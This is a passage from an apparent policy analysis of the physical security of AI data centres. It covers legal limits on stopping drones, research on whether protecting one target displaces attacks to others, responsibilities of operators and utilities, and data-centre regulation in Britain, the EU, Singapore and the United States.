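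Private companies have little legal power to stop drones. In the United States, a guard who shoots down a drone or jams its signal may be committing a federal crime, and could endanger other aircraft or people below. Until December 2025, only certain federal agencies could lawfully disable a threatening drone. A defence law then extended that power to trained and certified state and local police, but not to data centre operators.

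Some methods of detecting drones can also break the law, because they intercept communications. Police1 therefore advises agencies to understand the legal limits before they buy equipment. An operator can still record sightings, preserve the evidence and tell the police. It can also use its own authorised drone to inspect the site of an alarm before sending anyone in. A sighting alone is poor evidence of hostility, since the pilot might be a surveyor, a journalist or a teenager flying for fun.

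These measures would not stop a military attack. Brian Levine, a former US Justice Department prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that data centres can do very little to protect themselves from a bomb dropped by a fighter jet. Only governments can provide air defence or negotiate an end to the war. An operator's main options are to choose where to build and to keep copies of data elsewhere.

### Whether protection moves the attacks elsewhere

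Veilleux-Lepage and the Counter Extremism Project think stronger protection at company headquarters and large data centres may push attackers towards easier targets, such as contractors, power supplies or local officials. Criminologists call this displacement. If it always happened, guards and fences would change the target of an attack but not prevent it.

Research on ordinary crime suggests that protecting one target doesn't usually shift crime elsewhere. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier, such as locks, lighting and cameras. The evaluations contained 574 observations of what happened to other places, times, targets or types of crime. Crime was displaced in 26% of these observations. In 27% there was a "diffusion of benefits", meaning that crime also fell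 where nobody had added protection.

The 26% is a share of observations, not of prevented crimes. In the thirteen studies that allowed a comparison, the measures generally prevented more crimes than they moved to nearby areas. Many offenders act on opportunities they happen to come across, and may give up if those disappear.

Terrorists may be more persistent than burglars because they often want to serve a cause and can do so in several ways. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) studied international terrorism before and after governments introduced new protections. Aircraft hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Attacks on US embassies fell after the government fortified the buildings, but assassinations of officials outside them increased.

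The embassy result is the closest parallel to the worry about data centres, since the violence seems to have moved from buildings to people. But the attackers were organised groups in the 1970s and 1980s that could choose among targets in many countries, and other events may have influenced the timing. The Secret Service study provides some evidence that individuals also switch targets.

Whether protecting one target shifts attacks to another therefore probably depends on the attacker. States and anarchist networks have many other targets that would suit them, while someone who hates one particular data centre campus may have none, though he might turn his anger on the councillor who approved it.

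The recent attacks can't show which of these patterns is more common. Outside war, no saboteur is known to have damaged a working AI data centre, but people have attacked construction sites, power supplies and homes. Strong protection may have pushed attackers towards these targets, or they may have wanted them from the start. To find out, researchers would need to compare attacks on the surrounding targets before and after operators strengthened security, and do the same around similar sites where security didn't change.

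The harm from displacement can matter more than how often it happens. Suppose new fences prevent ten attacks on empty buildings and one of the ten attackers goes to an official's home instead. The number of attacks has fallen by 90%, but the remaining one may kill someone. A company that strengthens security at its campus should therefore tell the utility, contractors and local officials, and help them with the cheaper precautions.

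Redundancy makes a data centre a less useful target for an attacker who wants to interrupt a service, because the service can continue from another site. It won't discourage an attacker who mainly wants publicity, because a photograph of a burning building may satisfy him even if no user notices an outage.

### Who has to do what

The operator is responsible for its site's security, according to the owners' edition of NPSA's *Data Centre Security*. In a building with several tenants, each customer may add protection around its own machines. The customers' edition tells them to ask whether the site has physically separate communications routes and varied power supplies. Customers also have to decide whether to pay for copies elsewhere, and many learned after the strikes in the Gulf how much that decision mattered.

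Utilities look after the lines and substations they own. Bloomberg Government reports that some data centre operators are now building their own substations. This gives them more control over the last part of their supply, but they still depend on the grid. Police and firefighters respond to emergencies, while national agencies hold most of the intelligence about hostile states. The Counter Extremism Project warns that each of these organisations may have only part of the information needed to recognise a threat.

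Police1 is most concerned about the smallest partner, the local police force. A company may own data centres in several states, while the force that answers its emergency calls may have only a few officers available. The article gives no figures on how often this happens, but it is easy to imagine in a rural county that has just approved a campus worth billions of dollars.

Police1 suggests that operators help with training, exercises and specialised equipment. This seems fair, because local taxpayers would otherwise pay for part of a rich company's security. However, residents may reasonably doubt that officers will be impartial at the next protest if the developer paid for their vehicles. A county could reduce this problem by charging a public fee and letting elected officials decide how to spend it, while giving the company no say in how the police treat protesters.

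It was unclear who in Washington was responsible for protecting data centres when experts spoke to a House Homeland Security subcommittee on 29 April 2026. They said the federal government needed to do more to recognise and prevent attacks on data centres. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argued that the resilience of data centres deserved as much attention as the debate over building them.

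The FBI had already increased its contact with data centre owners. Scott Algeier, who runs an information-sharing group for technology companies and testified at the hearing, said the group's data centre members were in regular contact with the FBI's office in Northern Virginia. He also said CISA had been largely silent since a partial government shutdown began. The agency had wanted to study how data centre failures could spread to sectors such as healthcare, but the shutdown stopped that work.

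### What the law requires

Britain named data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, alongside energy, water and the emergency services. The government promised operators closer support from the security agencies and better coordination in an emergency. But it acknowledges in a policy paper that data centres still face no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience.

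The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would change this. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, it would cover most data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing capacity, though the threshold would be 10 megawatts for those that serve only their owner. Operators would have to take appropriate and proportionate measures to manage risks, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise them. The bill's definition of a data centre includes the site's power, cooling and security systems, so the bill is relevant to physical disruption even though it is mainly a cyber law.

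The bill has progressed slowly. The King's Speech in May 2026 carried it over to a new session of Parliament, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). In October the government said it would consider strengthening the bill against risks from AI, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). On 19 October it tabled an amendment about learning from AI-related cyber incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Neither proposal is about arson or sabotage. Even after the bill becomes law, its duties will begin only once ministers have made further regulations and written codes of practice, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*.

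Britain has also begun to offer incentives. Under the Data Centre Covenant of 28 October, a project the government considers "strategic" can get help with its grid connection if it passes five tests, including one on security. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) notes that the government has not yet settled what "strategic" means. The security test emphasises secure computing for public services, information-sharing and strong cyber standards, so a developer could perhaps pass it without doing much more about physical security.

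Two European Union laws from 2022 cover the protection of data centres. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive addresses physical threats, including sabotage and terrorism, in eleven sectors. Digital infrastructure is one of these sectors, but the directive exempts it from the main duties on companies, such as preparing resilience plans, unless a country chooses to go further. Data centres fall mainly under the NIS2 Directive, which requires operators to manage risks to their systems and the physical environment around those systems, and to give an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. Many governments missed the October 2024 deadline for putting these directives into national law, so operators' duties have taken effect at different times across the EU.

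Singapore regulates data centres more directly. Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, reports that Parliament passed a law on 7 October requiring data centres that need at least 10 megawatts to hold a licence. Licence holders must protect their sites and systems, prepare continuity and recovery plans, and report certain disruptions. About two-thirds of the country's 70 or so data centres exceed the size or revenue thresholds. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore. Officials are still writing the detailed requirements, so nobody can yet compare them with the protection operators already provide.

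In the United States, a national security memorandum of April 2024 lists 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but data centres are not one of them. Some fall under information technology or communications, so different agencies may be responsible for similar buildings. The American Security Project wants AI data centres to become the seventeenth sector, with CISA in charge. It argues that one agency would then coordinate the response to an attack, and that it would be easier to set security standards and require incident reports.

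| Place | Status of data centres | Main duties on operators | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Critical national infrastructure since 2024 | Proposed duty to manage risks proportionately | Bill still before Parliament on 19 October |
| European Union | Digital infrastructure under two directives | Manage risks and report serious incidents | In force through national laws |
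| Singapore | Licensed above certain thresholds | Physical security, continuity plans and incident reports | Law passed on 7 October; detailed rules to follow |
| United States | No sector of their own | Varies by state, customer and industry | Proposals for a seventeenth sector |

As of April, the Trump administration had given no sign that it wanted new security requirements specific to data centres, according to Bloomberg Government. Owners, many of them large technology companies, continued to set most of the standards themselves. In *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, published by CSIS in mid-November, Rajic (2026) was still urging policymakers to consider how to protect the physical sites.

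### The case against designation

Designating data centres as critical national infrastructure does not protect them by itself. Britain's data centres have had this status for two years without any minimum requirements. The status can help officials decide whom to call and whom to brief, but an operator could get much of this benefit from a contact number and a yearly drill.

The duties that come with the status also cost money. Under the new bill, British regulators could recover their costs from the companies they supervise, but they would have to consult the companies first and could not make a profit, according to techUK's *What are the key areas of focus*. Microsoft worries that companies running both a cloud service and the data centres behind it will have to meet two overlapping sets of rules for the same operations. In Singapore, some members of Parliament asked whether the new requirements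 would drive investment to neighbouring countries, though all of them supported the bill.

The largest companies can afford basic physical security. The American Security Project estimates that the United States needs an extra $2 billion for cyber and physical defences by 2030, which is less than 0.3% of what the biggest technology companies planned to invest in 2026 alone. It also calls for at least $500 billion of additional computing capacity, partly for redundancy. A small operator just above the British threshold of 1 megawatt has much less money than the owner of a campus a thousand times larger, so what counts as "proportionate" security will matter a great deal to it.

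Secrecy is harder to deal with. Governments have good reasons to keep security plans confidential, but a developer could use the same reasons to withhold its expected water use or noise test results. Officials could prevent this by listing the information that must remain public whether or not a site is designated. Otherwise, designation might worsen the most common complaints about data centres and give residents another reason to think they are being ignored.

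The most serious objection to naming data centres as a critical sector is that it could lead to harsher penalties for protesters. More than a dozen US states have increased the penalties for trespassing on critical infrastructure or disrupting it since Oklahoma did so in 2017. In Britain, the Public Order Act 2023 allows a prison sentence of up to 12 months for interfering with "key national infrastructure". These laws have their own lists of what is covered, so naming data centres as a critical sector doesn't automatically add them, but it gives legislators an easy argument for doing so. The British government can extend its list by regulation, and in late 2025 it proposed adding life-sciences sites.

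Some security material blurs protesters with attackers. A chart in Security on Screen's *Data Centre Threat Report* (2026) lists Friends of the Earth and Global Justice Now alongside organised crime and espionage by hostile states. Site managers may need to know about a demonstration to keep the gates clear, but a guard who sees the campaigners on that chart may expect an attack.

The American Security Project makes a related mistake in arguing for more protection. It says that protesters and anti-AI groups have used homemade explosives against equipment outside data centres, citing WIRED's article on the leaked police reports, but no known American attack fits that description. A government that accepted the claim might plan for a violent protest movement of which there is no public record.

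These objections are stronger against some forms of designation than others. A government could require large operators to test their recovery plans, report serious incidents and practise with the emergency services without creating any new offence for protesters. It could also regulate particular services instead of every building that a company owns. The British Treasury does this with technology suppliers to banks. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, regulators oversee only the services on which the financial system depends. A government taking the same approach to data centres would start with the hospital records, payments and emergency calls that must keep working, and check whether each could continue if any one site burned down.
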